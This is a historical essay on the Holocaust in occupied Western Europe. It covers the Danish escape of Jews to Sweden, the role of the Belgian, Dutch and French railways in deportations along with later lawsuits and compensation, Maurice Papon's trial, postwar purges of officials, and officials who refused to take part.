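### The coast guard, the police and the courts

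Denmark had set up a coast guard of more than 1,000 men under the cooperation policy, partly to stop people leaving illegally. Mogensen considers its conduct decisive. Many officers ignored the departures, which did not require them to resign or protest, and others helped to get the boats out. If they had done their normal job, refugees could hardly have left from the harbours. Most of the officers might not have acted this way a year earlier, when the government was still asking the public to cooperate.

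The Danish police could be equally unhelpful to the Germans. On 12 and 13 October the Gestapo in Aalborg, in northern Denmark, arrested two Jewish families and handed them to the Danish police for investigation. One couple, with an eight-year-old child and a four-month-old baby, told the police they would go back to Copenhagen. They left the next day and sailed to Sweden that week.

In October the Gestapo also arrested 57 people who had helped Jews escape and turned them over to the Danish authorities. The maximum sentence was three months, and many helpers received little or no punishment. Humanity in Action reports that some courts let them out by the back door after sentencing. The Justice Ministry had made concessions for three years to keep Danes' trials in Danish courts, and here that policy protected people who defied the Germans. The helpers could not count on this leniency in advance.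 On the night of 9 October, a student died when the Gestapo interrupted a crossing and shots were exchanged.

At first a crossing cost an average of 2,000 kroner a person, when an industrial worker earned about 2 kroner an hour. The price later fell to 500 kroner. Fishermen received most of the money, but some coast guard staff also took payment. The groups that organized the escape raised about half the total cost, so people without money also got across, though often later than the rich.

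### The restraint of the German forces

The Germans knew before the raid that the Danish coastal police were not stopping people, but did not replace them. Mogensen finds that the German navy intercepted no boats carrying Jewish refugees at sea. It had moved its patrol crews to minesweeping on 1 October. At least 1,300 German order policemen remained in Copenhagen during the escape but did almost nothing to prevent it.

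One energetic officer could still cause many arrests. Hans Juhl of the Gestapo and a handful of men were responsible for more than half of the arrests after the raid, most of them around the port of Elsinore. In one night, they and soldiers they called in caught 107 people near the fishing village of Gilleleje, 85 of them in the church loft.

On 4 October Svenningsen told Best that Danish civil servants were deeply shaken, but would probably stay at their posts if the Germans took no further extreme measures against the Jews. Unlike Frederiks in the Netherlands, Svenningsen tied his protest to something the Germans wanted. Best replied that he did not regret that some Jews had escaped. The next day Best told Berlin that the aim had been to rid Denmark of Jews, not to carry out a successful "headhunt", and that he had achieved that aim.

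It is unlikely that the Germans intended all along to drive the Jews to Sweden, although some historians have concluded that they did. In Jewish Virtual Library's *Ribbentrop to Hitler Concerning Deportation of Danish Jews*, the German foreign minister passes on Best's request for another fifty security policemen and a ship for at least 5,000 people. Best's telegram of 5 October also gave him a convenient way to explain why the ship was almost empty. He probably undermined the plan for his own reasons after Hitler had approved it.

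### Why nearly all the Jews in Denmark survived

The Danish rescue is commonly explained by the closeness of Sweden and the small number of Jews in Denmark, and Norway is the best test of both explanations. Norway had a long border with Sweden and far fewer Jews than Denmark, but more than a third of them died. Both conditions made the Danish rescue possible, since a few hundred boat trips could not have evacuated the Jews of Amsterdam. But Norway's national police, unlike Denmark's, made the arrests.

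The late date probably mattered more. By October 1943 most Danes expected Germany to lose, and the government's fall had freed officials from its policy of cooperation. Mogensen believes the coast guard, the public and Sweden would have been less helpful before 1943. But the Hungarian deportations took place even later, under a government that wanted them, so the prospect of German defeat was not enough to make officials refuse.

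The intact Danish state helped delay the persecution of Jews in Denmark. For more than three years, the Germans thought they would lose its cooperation if they persecuted the Jews. France also had its own government, but Vichy used its freedom to write anti-Jewish laws. Jews in Denmark were protected because the Danish government refused such laws and the Germans valued its cooperation.

That protection ended on 29 August 1943, and the escape then depended heavily on German restraint. With 1,300 men and a few patrol boats, Best could have caught many more people. His restraint was partly a result of Danish policy, because he wanted the permanent secretaries to keep working with him. The Israeli historian Leni Yahil attributed the rescue to the Danes' democratic national character. The indignation she describes was real and widespread, but her explanation is hard to reconcile with the treatment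 of refugees and communists.

### The arrest of the Danish police

The police kept their posts for another year. In May 1944 Best demanded that they guard certain businesses against sabotage by the resistance. Svenningsen was inclined to agree, but the police organisations objected, and in June the Danes refused.

On 19 September 1944 German forces began arresting the police in the main cities. Tamm explains that the Germans doubted the force's loyalty in the last phase of the war. They deported nearly 2,000 of about 10,000 policemen to concentration camps, first Neuengamme and then Buchenwald. They also imprisoned Eivind Larsen, who had repeatedly defended the police for not acting against demonstrators. Danish officials negotiated for the deported men, and in December the Germans moved most of them to a prisoner-of-war camp, where conditions were better. Between 80 and 90 died in captivity.

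The Germans did punish a police force they considered unreliable, but only after more than four years, and the escape of the Jews was not the immediate cause. Denmark had no regular police for the rest of the occupation. On 11 October the Ministry of Justice instructed municipalities in a circular to appoint local watchmen, who could arrest people caught in the act and send a report to the prosecutor.

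## The railways that carried the deportees

The Germans deported Jews from the Netherlands, Belgium and France by train, and relied on the national railway companies to do it: Dutch Railways (NS), the Belgian SNCB and the French SNCF. They used ships to deport Jews from Norway and some of those they caught in Denmark. Railway staff had to fit one more train into the timetable and drive it to the border, but did not have to decide who was Jewish or take anyone from their home.

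### How the Germans ordered a train

The procedure for arranging deportation trains is best known for Belgium, thanks to Nico Wouters's *La SNCB et les déportations* (2023), a study for the Belgian Senate. When the staff of the Mechelen transit camp had enough prisoners, they informed the German security police in Brussels. Kurt Asche, who ran its Jewish section, had the Reich Security Main Office in Berlin confirm a date. His section then ordered a special train (*Sonderzug*) from the German railway directorate in Brussels. The camp staff learned the date two to four days ahead, which gave them time to rehearse the boarding with the prisoners.

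Once a German traffic office had approved the order, Belgian railway staff took over most of the work. Dispatchers gave the train a number, prepared a timetable and waited for every station on the route to confirm. The driver got his papers from a stationmaster or depot. Belgian crews drove to the border, where German crews replaced them. Fifteen to twenty German policemen guarded the train on the journey to Auschwitz, which covered about 1,200 kilometres and took two or three days. The first 19 transports used third-class carriages, but so many people escaped that the Germans switched to goods wagons.

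In a secret instruction of January 1942, the Germans made the heads of Belgian railway services personally responsible for the punctuality and safety of special trains, and allowed only "totally reliable" staff to work on them. Wouters thinks the SNCB probably used a group of trusted drivers for the deportations, though he has no list of them. The rules covered all special trains. The 1944 version mentions "leading personalities" on board, so the Germans probably wrote some of the precautions to protect their own senior officials.

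NS played much the same part. Dirk Mulder of the Westerbork memorial, quoted by RNZ (2019), said the company complied with the German order to provide trains. The Germans paid and left NS to work out the timetable. According to the usual account, Dutch crews drove the trains from Westerbork to the border at Nieuweschans, and French crews drove the trains from France as far as Novéant, on the edge of annexed Lorraine.

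NS also moved prisoners within the Netherlands, on ordinary trains as well as special ones. *Beladen transport*, a NIOD pilot study (Savenije and Vastenhout, 2022), traces the journeys of Eugen Heilmann from The Hague. He entered Westerbork in August 1942, travelled between there and the Vught camp three times, and left Vught for Auschwitz in June 1944.

### The fare

The German state railway, the Reichsbahn, charged for deportees as it did for tourists. For special trains it charged the third-class fare of 4 pfennigs per person per kilometre, with half off for groups of 400 or more. On 14 July 1942 the Reich Transport Ministry told its regional directorates how to bill the trains carrying Jews from France, Belgium and the Netherlands to Auschwitz. The Mitteleuropäisches Reisebüro (MER), a travel agency that had arranged cheap group holidays before the war, was to handle the bookings.

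For a train with 1,000 people from Mechelen, the calculation would be:

1,000 people × 1,200 km × 0.02 Reichsmark = 24,000 Reichsmark

That is 24 marks a person, one way, mostly for the German part of the journey. At the same rate, the Belgian part, about 150 kilometres, would have cost about 3,000 marks, or 37,500 Belgian francs.

The SNCB received no payment from the German traffic directorate for most German traffic inside Belgium. In 2007 Wouters assumed that this included the deportation trains, but he has since changed his mind. A decree of July 1945 obliged Belgian companies to declare what the Germans had paid them, and the SNCB's finance director submitted a list that October. The list, kept in the file of a judicial investigation that the military prosecutor closed in 1947, records 41.9 million francs from the MER's Brussels office and 8.8 million from its Berlin office. Wouters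 cannot match the payments to particular trains, but he considers it almost certain that they included the fares of deported Jews, Roma and forced labourers.

Transporting 25,843 Jews and Roma 150 kilometres at the group rate would have earned the SNCB only about 1 million francs, or 2% of the nearly 51 million it received. This is a rough estimate, since the company's invoices no longer exist. The agency also paid for other special trains, including those for some of the 190,000 Belgians forced to work in Germany. Some press reports implied that the whole sum came from deporting Jews and Roma. European Jewish Press' *Belgian national railways company urged to apologize for its role*, for example, mentions the sum alongside the number of Jews and Roma deported.

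NS reportedly received about €2.5 million in today's money (DutchNews.nl, 2020), or less than €25 for each of the more than 100,000 deportees. These sums are too small to have been an important motive for either company, but the tariff and the bill show that staff processed the trains as normal business.

### Requisition, contract and "military trains"

After the war, railway companies could defend themselves by saying that the occupier had requisitioned their services. Article 52 of the Hague Regulations allowed this only for the needs of the occupying army, which did not include taking families to Auschwitz.

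The Belgian national railway, the SNCB, treated deportation trains as "military trains" and so avoided the question of whether to run them. It had gone back to work in June 1940 on condition that its staff could remain loyal to Belgium, but it and the Germans never agreed which transports this condition ruled out. By early 1941 its managers had tacitly accepted German military traffic to keep Belgium supplied with food. Wouters finds no sign that they ever discussed the deportation trains separately. When the word "deportation" appears in their minutes, it refers to railwaymen sent to work in Germany.

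Wouters doubts that dislike of foreign Jews is needed to explain why the SNCB did not object to the deportation trains, because it did not object to carrying Belgian resistance members and forced labourers either. Édouard Baers, the Antwerp prosecutor, by contrast, acted once arrests threatened other Belgians. The SNCB's managers seem to have overlooked the trains because they had already settled the general question in 1940.

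NS had a monopoly on the Dutch railways, and the state owned nearly all its shares. Savenije and Vastenhout found so little surviving correspondence about the deportation trains that they consider it impossible to reconstruct how the company made its decisions. Its annual reports and the minutes of its directors' meetings are also strikingly lacking in information about the trains. The historian A.J.C. Rüter, who published the standard account in 1960, wrote of "loyal cooperation" with the Germans. Willem Hupkes, who had run NS for much of the war, objected to the phrase, and criticism from railway circles delayed the book for several years.

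The SNCF was a mixed public-private company, with the French state as majority owner. It had to deal with both the Germans and Vichy, whose police filled many of the trains with deportees. Its lawyers later argued that it had acted under requisition. In a brief for a family suing the company, *Réponse aux observations complémentaires de la SNCF après réouverture des débats*, Rouquette (2007) disputed what "requisition" had meant. The label matters less than it seems to, because an occupier could pay for a requisitioned service and a company could protest against providing it.

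The SNCB had some room to protest. Its director general, Narcisse Rulot, obstructed the Germans more and more from late 1942, but they did not arrest him until February 1944. Wouters thinks the Germans tolerated him because they feared strikes and had nobody to replace him. Rulot never used this leverage against the deportation trains, and he left the trains out of the long defence he wrote after the war.

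### Drivers, saboteurs and the twentieth transport

Wouters found no file on any Belgian railwayman who refused to work on a deportation train. In the best-known French case, the driver Léon Bronchart refused to take a train of political prisoners from Montauban in October 1942. The Germans later deported him for other resistance activity.

Fear doesn't fully explain the lack of refusals, since many railwaymen took other risks. The SNCB recognised 6,799 of its staff as resisters after the war. Maurice Dauby, who ran the Belgian timetable office at the German directorate from May 1942, belonged to a network that passed information on German transports to the Allies. But resistance groups prioritised troop and supply trains, and most considered attacking a deportation train too dangerous.

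On 19 April 1943, three young men, Youra Livchitz, Jean Franklemon and Robert Maistriau, stopped the twentieth transport from Mechelen and freed 17 people. Another 219 jumped from the moving train afterwards. The Germans shot 26 of those who escaped and recaptured 90, so about 120 got away.

In the days before this transport, Gaston Schuind, the secretary-general of Justice, protested to the German military administration about the small children and old people due to travel on it. He pointed out that the old people could hardly be going to work. This was almost the only official Belgian protest against the trains themselves, and the SNCB did not act on it.

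In 1976, an interviewer treated one of the drivers, Albert Dumon, as someone who had helped the resistance by driving slowly. Nobody asked him why he had been given work that the Germans reserved for reliable men, or whether he had driven other such trains.

### The Dutch strike of September 1944

On 17 September 1944, the Dutch government in London ordered the railway workers to strike in support of the Allied landings around Arnhem. About 30,000 stopped work, and the strike lasted until the end of the war. By the time the strike began, the railway had carried some 107,000 Jews, according to *Dutch railroad reckons with Holocaust shame 70 years later*. The last deportation train from Westerbork had left four days earlier.

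The strike is the best available evidence of what an earlier refusal could have achieved. It shows that railwaymen would stop work in large numbers if their own government told them to. But the Germans brought in their own crews and kept their most important trains running. They also blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks, which contributed to the famine that winter.

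Rulot told investigators in December 1944 that it was absurd to think anyone could have forbidden Belgian drivers to drive German trains. Managers who agreed with him had a good practical argument, because the Germans ran so few deportation trains that they could have found other crews. Only 28 transports took Jews and Roma from Mechelen in two years, and usually one train a week left Westerbork. A Liège railway inspector recalled that the Germans kept a special brigade of drivers at the Kinkempois depot. A general strike would have been harder to break but would have threatened the whole population's food and coal.

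Deportation trains went unused in France in October 1942 after Vichy suspended its mass arrests, which also suggests that the Germans could replace trains more easily than policemen.

Delaying the trains could have saved lives in the summer of 1942. On the first transport from Mechelen, on 4 August, 832 of the 999 people had obeyed a written summons, but by the ninth, on 12 September, nobody on board had. Seventeen transports carried nearly 17,000 people by the end of October. If the SNCB had openly refused in August, the Germans would probably have found other crews within weeks, but some families might have used that time to hide. A public refusal would also have made it harder to believe that the deportees were going to ordinary labour service. It probably couldn't have stopped the deportations unless the police had refused too.

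On 24 August 1944, ten days before the Allies reached Brussels, the SNCB's managers finally told the Germans that they could no longer carry out German orders if the Allies entered Belgium, for "legal and moral" reasons.

### The Lipietz case and the American settlement

In May 1944 the SNCF carried four members of the Lipietz family from Toulouse towards Drancy in cattle wagons, according to Le Nouvel Observateur's *La cour administrative d'appel de Bordeaux annule la condamnation de la SNCF* (2007). Georges Lipietz and his half-brother were freed when the camp was liberated that August. They later sued the French state and the SNCF for complicity in their deportation.

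In June 2006 the administrative court in Toulouse found the French state and the SNCF liable and awarded €61,000, according to International Crimes Database's *Société Nationale des Chemis de Fer Francais v. Georges Lipietz and A*. The judges noted that the SNCF had never objected to transports of deportees and had billed for them at the third-class rate. The company's share of the damages was about a third, based on the amounts in Conseil d'État (2007). About 1,800 other people then asked it for compensation, according to BBC News' *French railways win WWII appeal* (2007).

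The appeal court in Bordeaux overturned the judgment against the SNCF in March 2007, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld that decision in December. Both held that administrative courts had no power to judge the company, which had been a private-law body during the war. They did not decide whether it had done wrong. The state's part of the award stood, in line with the liability the Conseil d'État had already accepted in the Papon case. A separate claim against the SNCF in the ordinary civil courts had failed because too much time had passed.

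Survivors in the United States began suing the SNCF in 2000. Federal courts dismissed their cases because American law generally protects foreign states and the companies they own from lawsuits. Legislators in Maryland and California then tried to make the SNCF's bids for rail contracts depend on its wartime record. In December 2014 the French state, not the SNCF, agreed to pay $60 million to a fund run by the American government for deportees and their families who could not claim under existing French schemes. In return, the United States agreed to help end the lawsuits.

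### Apologies and compensation in the Netherlands and Belgium

The Dutch long remembered their railway mainly for the strike. In 2005 Aad Veenman, the head of NS, apologised "from the bottom of his heart" (The Irish Times, *Dutch rail company to pay compensation over role in Holocaust*). The company agreed to individual payments only in 2018, after a threat of legal action and talks with Salo Muller, a former physiotherapist at the football club Ajax. NS trains had taken his parents from Amsterdam to Westerbork, and the Germans murdered them at Auschwitz.

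A committee under Job Cohen, a former mayor of Amsterdam, set the amounts in 2019. NL Times lists €15,000 for survivors, €7,500 for widows and for children born before the end of the war in Europe, and €5,000 for children born later. By August 2020, when applications closed, NS had paid 5,001 claims worth nearly €40 million, according to NL Times (2020). It also offered €5 million to memorial institutions, an amount Jewish organisations called disappointingly low. Muller then sought compensation from the German railway, which accepted no legal responsibility and pointed to its earlier donation to a German foundation, according to JURIST's *Netherlands Holocaust survivor seeks compensation from German railway* (2020).

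Belgium first commissioned historical research, and Wouters presented his findings in December 2023. The mobility minister then appointed a twelve-member "Group of Sages", which reported on 17 January 2025. The group recommended that the SNCB apologise officially but opposed individual compensation, according to The Forward's *Belgium’s railway should apologize but not pay for sending Jews*. Ynetnews' *Belgium refuses to compensate Auschwitz survivors deported via national trains* reports that one member, a judge whose parents had survived the Holocaust, refused to endorse the report and called it disrespectful.

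Dutch survivors received €15,000 while Belgian survivors were offered nothing, probably because of Muller's campaign and the threat of a lawsuit. The wartime conduct of the Dutch and Belgian railways, NS and the SNCB, was too similar to explain the difference.

Historians are still studying both companies. The Brussels railway museum Train World held an exhibition on the occupied SNCB from September 2025 to June 2026, which Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2026) describes. In the Netherlands, the Cohen committee had asked for a thorough study of the wartime transports. NIOD began one in January 2024 with NS funding and planned to complete it in 2026.

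## The trial of Maurice Papon and the postwar judgment of officials

The railway companies were sued for money, but hardly any of the officials who had organised the arrests stood trial for them. Maurice Papon did, more than fifty years later. He had been secretary-general of the prefecture in Bordeaux, which administered the Gironde department for the French state. He was the prefect's deputy and ranked well below a Dutch or Belgian secretary-general. According to The Irish Times' *Strasbourg says Papon trial unfair over denial of appeal*, he was the only Frenchman convicted of complicity in crimes against humanity for his role in deporting Jews.

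### The Jewish affairs office in Bordeaux

Papon was 31 when he arrived in Bordeaux in May 1942. He had risen quickly in the Interior Ministry, and he came with his patron, Maurice Sabatier, whom Laval had just made prefect. The judges who later sent Papon for trial found that Sabatier had given him wide powers over the prefecture's own departments, the police and gendarmerie, the internment camp at Mérignac outside the city, and the Jewish affairs office (European Court of Human Rights, *Papon v. France*, 2002).

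The Jewish affairs office kept a card file of the Jews in the department. When the Germans demanded a transport, French police arrested people listed in the file and usually took them to Mérignac. They then went by train to Drancy, and from there the Germans deported them to Auschwitz. By the usual account, Papon signed arrest, internment and transfer orders on the prefect's behalf.

The judges who sent Maurice Papon for trial counted 1,560 Jews, many of them children, deported in ten trainloads between June 1942 and August 1944. In *Papon* (2002), the Conseil d'État counted eleven convoys and described how Papon had gone beyond his orders. He had accepted direct authority over the Jewish affairs office, although his post did not require it. He had acted before his superiors' instructions arrived, to make the searches and arrests as fast and efficient as possible, and had tried to make four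 of the convoys as large as he could. He had also made sure that children living with foster families after the Germans had deported their parents could not be left off the trains.

Papon therefore did more than his job required, but there is little sign that he shared the Nazis' aims. A German report of April 1943 noted that he called himself a "collaborationist" in conversation, yet a panel of former resisters later accepted that he had belonged to the Resistance since January 1943. He was probably an ambitious official who wanted a good reputation with whoever won.

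### From the purge to the cabinet

In December 1944 the Interior Ministry's purge committee proposed that Papon keep his post, because he had shown a favourable attitude towards the Resistance. By then he was running the private office of the new government's commissioner in Bordeaux. He became prefect of Corsica in 1947 and head of the Paris police in 1958. In October 1961 police under his command killed Algerian demonstrators in Paris, perhaps as many as 200. He entered parliament in 1968 and was budget minister from 1978 to 1981.

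On 6 May 1981, between the two rounds of the presidential election, the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* began publishing articles about Papon's wartime conduct. Papon asked a committee of Resistance veterans to appoint a jury of honour. Sabatier told the jury that he took "full responsibility" for his prefecture's anti-Jewish repression. The jury recognised Papon as a resister but concluded that he should have resigned in July 1942, since no competent Resistance authority had told him to stay.

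Sabatier's statement shows how responsibility could move up a hierarchy without reaching anyone who would be seriously punished. In the postwar purge he was only suspended for some months on half pay, and in 1948 he received the Legion of Honour.

### The charges and the defence

Relatives of the deported filed the first criminal complaint in December 1981, and an investigating judge charged Papon in January 1983. Four years later the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, annulled most of the investigation because the prosecutor had not followed the special legal procedure for crimes officials committed in office. A new judge charged Papon again in 1988.

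Prosecutors disagreed with the investigating judges about what to charge Papon with. In 1995 the chief prosecutor in Bordeaux wanted to try him for complicity in abduction and false imprisonment over four groups of transports, but not for complicity in murder. In September 1996 the judges added murder and attempted murder, and sent him for trial over four police raids and eight transports. They held that he had knowingly helped the German security police carry out a concerted plan. In their view, he was convinced from the start that deportation led inevitably to death, even if he did not know how the Germans killed people.

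Papon's most important legal argument was that an accomplice to a crime against humanity had to share the criminal organisation's racial ideology, whereas he had only carried out administrative duties for the French state. If the courts had accepted this, routine compliance could never have amounted to complicity in such a crime. The Court of Cassation rejected the argument in January 1997, ruling that an accomplice need not have shared the main perpetrators' ideology or joined one of their organisations. Papon complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this changed the law after the event. In *Papon v. France (No. 2)* (2001), the court dismissed the complaint because international law had already made crimes against humanity punishable and the definition of complicity was a matter for French courts.

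Papon also said that he had obeyed orders, that his powers were limited, that he had got names removed from the lists, and that he had not known of the killing. His claim to have got names removed is difficult to reconcile with his claim of limited powers, because an official who could get some people off a transport had some say in who travelled on it. Even if he did save people this way, he would still have been responsible for the people he left on the lists.

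Papon's lawyers could also cite an instruction from the French authorities in London. On 8 January 1942 a Free French officer, Lieutenant Colonel Tissier, had told civil servants over the BBC to stay at their posts and do the work asked of them, and to sabotage it only if it harmed the nation and they could do so without risk. This was even more permissive than the Dutch Instructions of 1937, which prohibited certain acts. The investigating judges held that neither the broadcast, duress nor his superiors' orders could relieve Papon of responsibility. The broadcast is a fair reason for his staying in office in 1942, but Tissier had not told officials to act ahead of their orders.

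### The verdict of April 1998

The trial opened on 8 October 1997. Papon was 87 and had heart trouble, and after two days the court released him from custody for the rest of the trial. The hearings, which the court had expected to last two and a half months, took nearly six. Eighty-five witnesses testified, including a historian of Vichy, whose testimony the defence objected to because he had seen none of the events.

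The court insisted that it was trying a man, not a state or an administration. It refused to ask the jury whether Papon's resignation would have changed anything for the Jews of Bordeaux. That question matters to historians, but an act is still a crime even if someone else would have committed it.

On 2 April 1998, the court convicted Papon of complicity in unlawful arrests and detentions that amounted to crimes against humanity. It had deliberated for 19 hours on 768 questions. The conviction covered transports of July, August and October 1942 and January 1944. The court acquitted him of complicity in murder and attempted murder. It sentenced him to ten years in prison, while the prosecution had reportedly asked for twenty.

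According to the Conseil d'État, Papon's conviction covered 76 victims, about 5% of those deported from the department. The trial probably dealt only with people whose relatives or representatives had brought complaints.

Papon called the verdict contradictory. He argued that the court could not find both that he had wanted these people arrested as part of a plan to persecute and exterminate Jews and that he had not wanted them to die. French juries did not give reasons, so nobody can be sure how this one reasoned, but the two findings are compatible. Persecution is a crime against humanity in itself, and Papon could hardly have missed that he was helping to persecute people. The jury may have believed this while doubting that he knew the transports led to mass killing. That doubt is more plausible for July 1942 than for January 1944, when he had seen eighteen months of convoys leave and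 no families come back.

Papon appealed, but French law required him to surrender to custody first, and he fled to Switzerland. The Court of Cassation ruled that he had lost his right to appeal. After the Swiss expelled him, he went to prison in late 1999. In July 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that denying him the appeal had been unfair. French judges released him that September because of ill health. The Court of Cassation made the conviction final on 11 June 2004, according to the International Crimes Database's *Papon v. France*. He died in 2007.

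### Dividing the damages between Papon and the state

The Bordeaux court also ordered Papon to pay the victims' families and associations 4.72 million francs (about €720,000) in damages and costs. He asked the state to pay all of it, since he had acted as its official.

French law distinguishes between a service fault, for which the administration pays, and a personal fault, for which the official pays. Boissard (2002), the legal adviser who presented the case to the Conseil d'État, used a nineteenth-century formula in which a service fault reveals an administrator who is "more or less subject to error" and a personal fault reveals the man, with his weaknesses and passions. Where both faults contributed to the damage, the judges divide the compensation between the administration and the official. In her example, from 1951 case law, a drunk driver had an accident in an official lorry whose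 brakes the administration had neglected, and the state paid half.

On 12 April 2002 the Conseil d'État ordered the French state to pay half of the damages awarded against Papon. The judges found Papon personally at fault because German pressure alone could not explain his conduct, and its consequences were grave enough to make it inexcusable. But they found the French administration at fault too. Without direct German compulsion, it had set up the Mérignac camp, given the prefect power to intern foreign Jews from October 1940, created the Jewish affairs office with its card file, and ordered policemen and officials to help. These measures would have made deportation easier no matter who held Papon's post.

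The historian Baruch (2011), in *Réparer l'irréparable*, stresses that the 2002 ruling ended fifty years of contrary case law. The restored Republic had declared Vichy's anti-Jewish acts void in 1944, and courts had concluded that it owed nothing for their consequences. The 2002 judges reasoned instead that if the acts were void because they were plainly illegal, officials who applied them could have been at fault, and the state was answerable.

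Baruch also writes that Papon's crime was itself a service fault. The judges separated the two more carefully, attributing one fault to Papon and another to the administration. Their approach is better for judging routine compliance, because neither the official nor the institution can shift all the blame to the other. The equal shares are harder to defend, since the judges called the division fair in the circumstances without explaining how they had arrived at it.

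Madeleine Hoffman-Glemane, whose father had been arrested in Paris in 1941 and deported to Auschwitz, then sought €280,000 from the state and the SNCF. French courts had more than 400 similar claims before them. In an opinion of 16 February 2009, the Conseil d'État (2009) confirmed that the state was liable for arrests, internments and transfers to transit camps that the occupier had not directly forced on it. Baruch considers the word "directly" crucial. German pressure was real, but he argues that it followed from a policy of collaboration that Vichy had chosen.

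The judges nevertheless awarded no new compensation. They held that pensions, payments to orphans and other schemes since 1945 had compensated the victims as far as possible, and that President Jacques Chirac's speech of July 1995 had given them the solemn recognition that money could not. Expatica's *French court rules out reparations for Jewish deportees* (2009) presents the decision as a defeat for the claimants, while Baruch admires it for giving public acknowledgement a place in law. Both views are reasonable, since the state accepted responsibility when it no longer had to pay anything more.

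### Bousquet, Leguay and Rød

René Bousquet, who had negotiated the arrests of 1942, came before France's High Court in 1949. By the usual account, the court acquitted him of harming national defence and sentenced him to five years' loss of civic rights for serving Vichy. It lifted the penalty immediately because he had helped the Resistance. He then went into banking. In April 1992 the Bordeaux judges charged him with crimes against humanity as well, but a gunman killed him outside his home in June 1993.

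Jean Leguay, René Bousquet's representative in Paris, had a successful business career after the war. In 1979 he became the first Frenchman charged with crimes against humanity, over the Vel d'Hiv roundup. He died ten years later without having been tried.

In Norway, the courts that tried Knut Rød gave more weight to his work for the Resistance than to the arrests he had organised in Oslo. He was acquitted in 1946, the Supreme Court set the judgment aside, and a second trial in 1948 ended in another acquittal. The judges are usually said to have accepted that he had to take part in the action against the Jews in order to keep helping the Resistance from inside the police. On this reasoning, they accepted the lesser-evil argument and treated the sacrifice of Jewish families as justified by the protection of other Norwegians. Rød returned to the force and served until he retired.

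### The Dutch purge

The Dutch body that purged the public service received about 30,000 files, including 8,500 on civil administration and 5,600 on the police. By April 1946 the authorities had dismissed 10,558 officials. But Bakker finds that they did not consider the Aryan declaration, the registration of Jews, the transports or most of the arrests. Courts convicted policemen who had robbed, extorted or beaten people, but did not hold a constable accountable for bringing a family to the assembly point if he had done it politely.

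| Official | Wartime part in the persecution | Postwar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Karel Frederiks, Interior | Passed on the measures against Jewish officials; oversaw the registration | Honourable dismissal |
| Jacob Lentz, population registers | Ran the register of Jews | Three years in prison, for other work |
| Hans Max Hirschfeld, economic affairs | Cooperated in removing Jews from business | Honourable discharge with thanks |
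| Robert Verwey, Social Affairs | Sent nearly 8,000 Jewish men to labour camps | Dismissal with 70% of his pension rights |

The investigators blamed Frederiks for weakening resistance to the Germans. They did not doubt his loyalty to "Queen and Fatherland", and they credited him with preventing much suffering by staying in office. They did not reproach him over the Jews. Lentz went to prison for registering people for forced labour and for a ration card designed to cut off the Resistance. A leading industrialist chaired the inquiry into Hirschfeld and wrote of him with admiration. Hirschfeld later administered Marshall aid and represented the Netherlands in Indonesia.

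The Supreme Court also kept almost all its justices. The government dismissed the court's wartime president, J. van Loon, and suspended the other justices, but soon reversed the suspensions. Jan Donner, who had signed the Aryan declaration as a justice, became the court's president in 1946.

The historian Peter Romijn, whose work Bakker uses, found that the authorities running the purge judged mayors partly by how useful they would be after the war. The country needed housing, food and working town halls, so it had good reason not to dismiss everyone who had signed a form in 1940. But it could have kept them in their posts and still recorded that they had done wrong.

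### Treason law and the arrests of Jews

Belgian military prosecutors examined the Antwerp raids too, but no court seems to have convicted a policeman there just for taking part in them. Leon Delwaide, the wartime mayor, returned to politics and later ran the city's port. JURIST's *Belgium complicit in WWII Holocaust persecution* reports that the Senate's investigation concluded that Belgian courts had failed to hold the authorities accountable. In Expatica's *Belgian authorities were 'active' in Jewish Holocaust* (2005), Nico Wouters, one of the investigators, found that courts and administrations had systematically denied that the persecution of the Jews was "a condemnable act".

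The laws that postwar courts used partly explain this. Treason is a crime against the state, so prosecutors asked whether an official had helped the enemy or betrayed his country. They looked for evidence that he had joined the party, worn a German uniform, denounced people or helped the German war effort. A clerk who had kept a register on his own ministry's instructions had none of these on his record. And because the offence was disloyalty, evidence of loyalty counted as a defence. Papon, Bousquet and Rød could all point to help they had given the Resistance, although that help had done nothing for the people they had arrested.

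The law only partly explains how officials were judged after the war. The Dutch authorities punished Verwey for sending Dutch workers to Germany but ignored the Jewish men he had sent to camps inside the Netherlands, though they could have judged both acts by the same standard. In Belgium, two prosecutors had warned policemen during the occupation that arrests without a basis in Belgian law were crimes, so ordinary criminal law would have been enough to prosecute such arrests. Those who ran the purges mostly saw the nation as the victim of the occupation, and did not see the persecution of the Jews as a separate wrong that their own officials had helped to commit.

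The concept of crimes against humanity avoided this problem because it concerns what perpetrators did to civilians, whether or not the perpetrators were loyal to the state. The Nuremberg charter defined these crimes in 1945, but France abolished the time limit for prosecuting them only in 1964 and first charged a French official with them in 1979. By the time the Bordeaux case came to court, Sabatier, Leguay and Bousquet were dead.

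## Officials and police who refused or obstructed

Camille Ernst was secretary-general of the prefecture in Montpellier, the post Maurice Papon held in Bordeaux, and like Papon he had authority over the local police. Yad Vashem's *Righteous Among the Nations in France* describes how he warned Jews of coming arrests, issued special orders that let foreign Jews stay in his district, and helped bring hundreds of Jewish children out of the internment camps of the south-west. Vichy eventually asked him to explain why so many of his operations had failed. He couldn't, and he was imprisoned in Dachau. He returned in 1945.

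After the war, officials who had complied often claimed that refusing would have meant death. Ernst took a serious risk, but he obstructed the arrests for some time before anyone stopped him. The penalties for other officials who refused ranged from none to execution, depending mostly on the country, the date and how openly they refused.

### Open refusal

At the end of August 1942, French police held 1,016 foreign Jews in a camp at Vénissieux, outside Lyon, after arresting them across ten departments in the roundup in the unoccupied zone. The regional prefect wanted soldiers for the operation, but General Pierre Robert de Saint-Vincent, the military governor of Lyon, refused to let his troops escort the prisoners. According to Comité français pour Yad Vashem's *L'exemplarité du général Pierre Robert de Saint Vincent* (2020), he lost his command at once and had to spend two years in hiding.

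His refusal did not stop the transfer, and 545 people left for Drancy. But it quickly became public, and by 10 September *Vichy Persecution of Jews* (Press, 1942) had reported his dismissal to newspaper readers in New Zealand. The bishops were protesting in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much his example added to the pressure on Laval. The general's grandson believes that he drew the strength to refuse from Amitié Chrétienne, a Christian aid network he had helped to found. He was also already in contact with officers planning armed resistance, so he was much less isolated than most officials.

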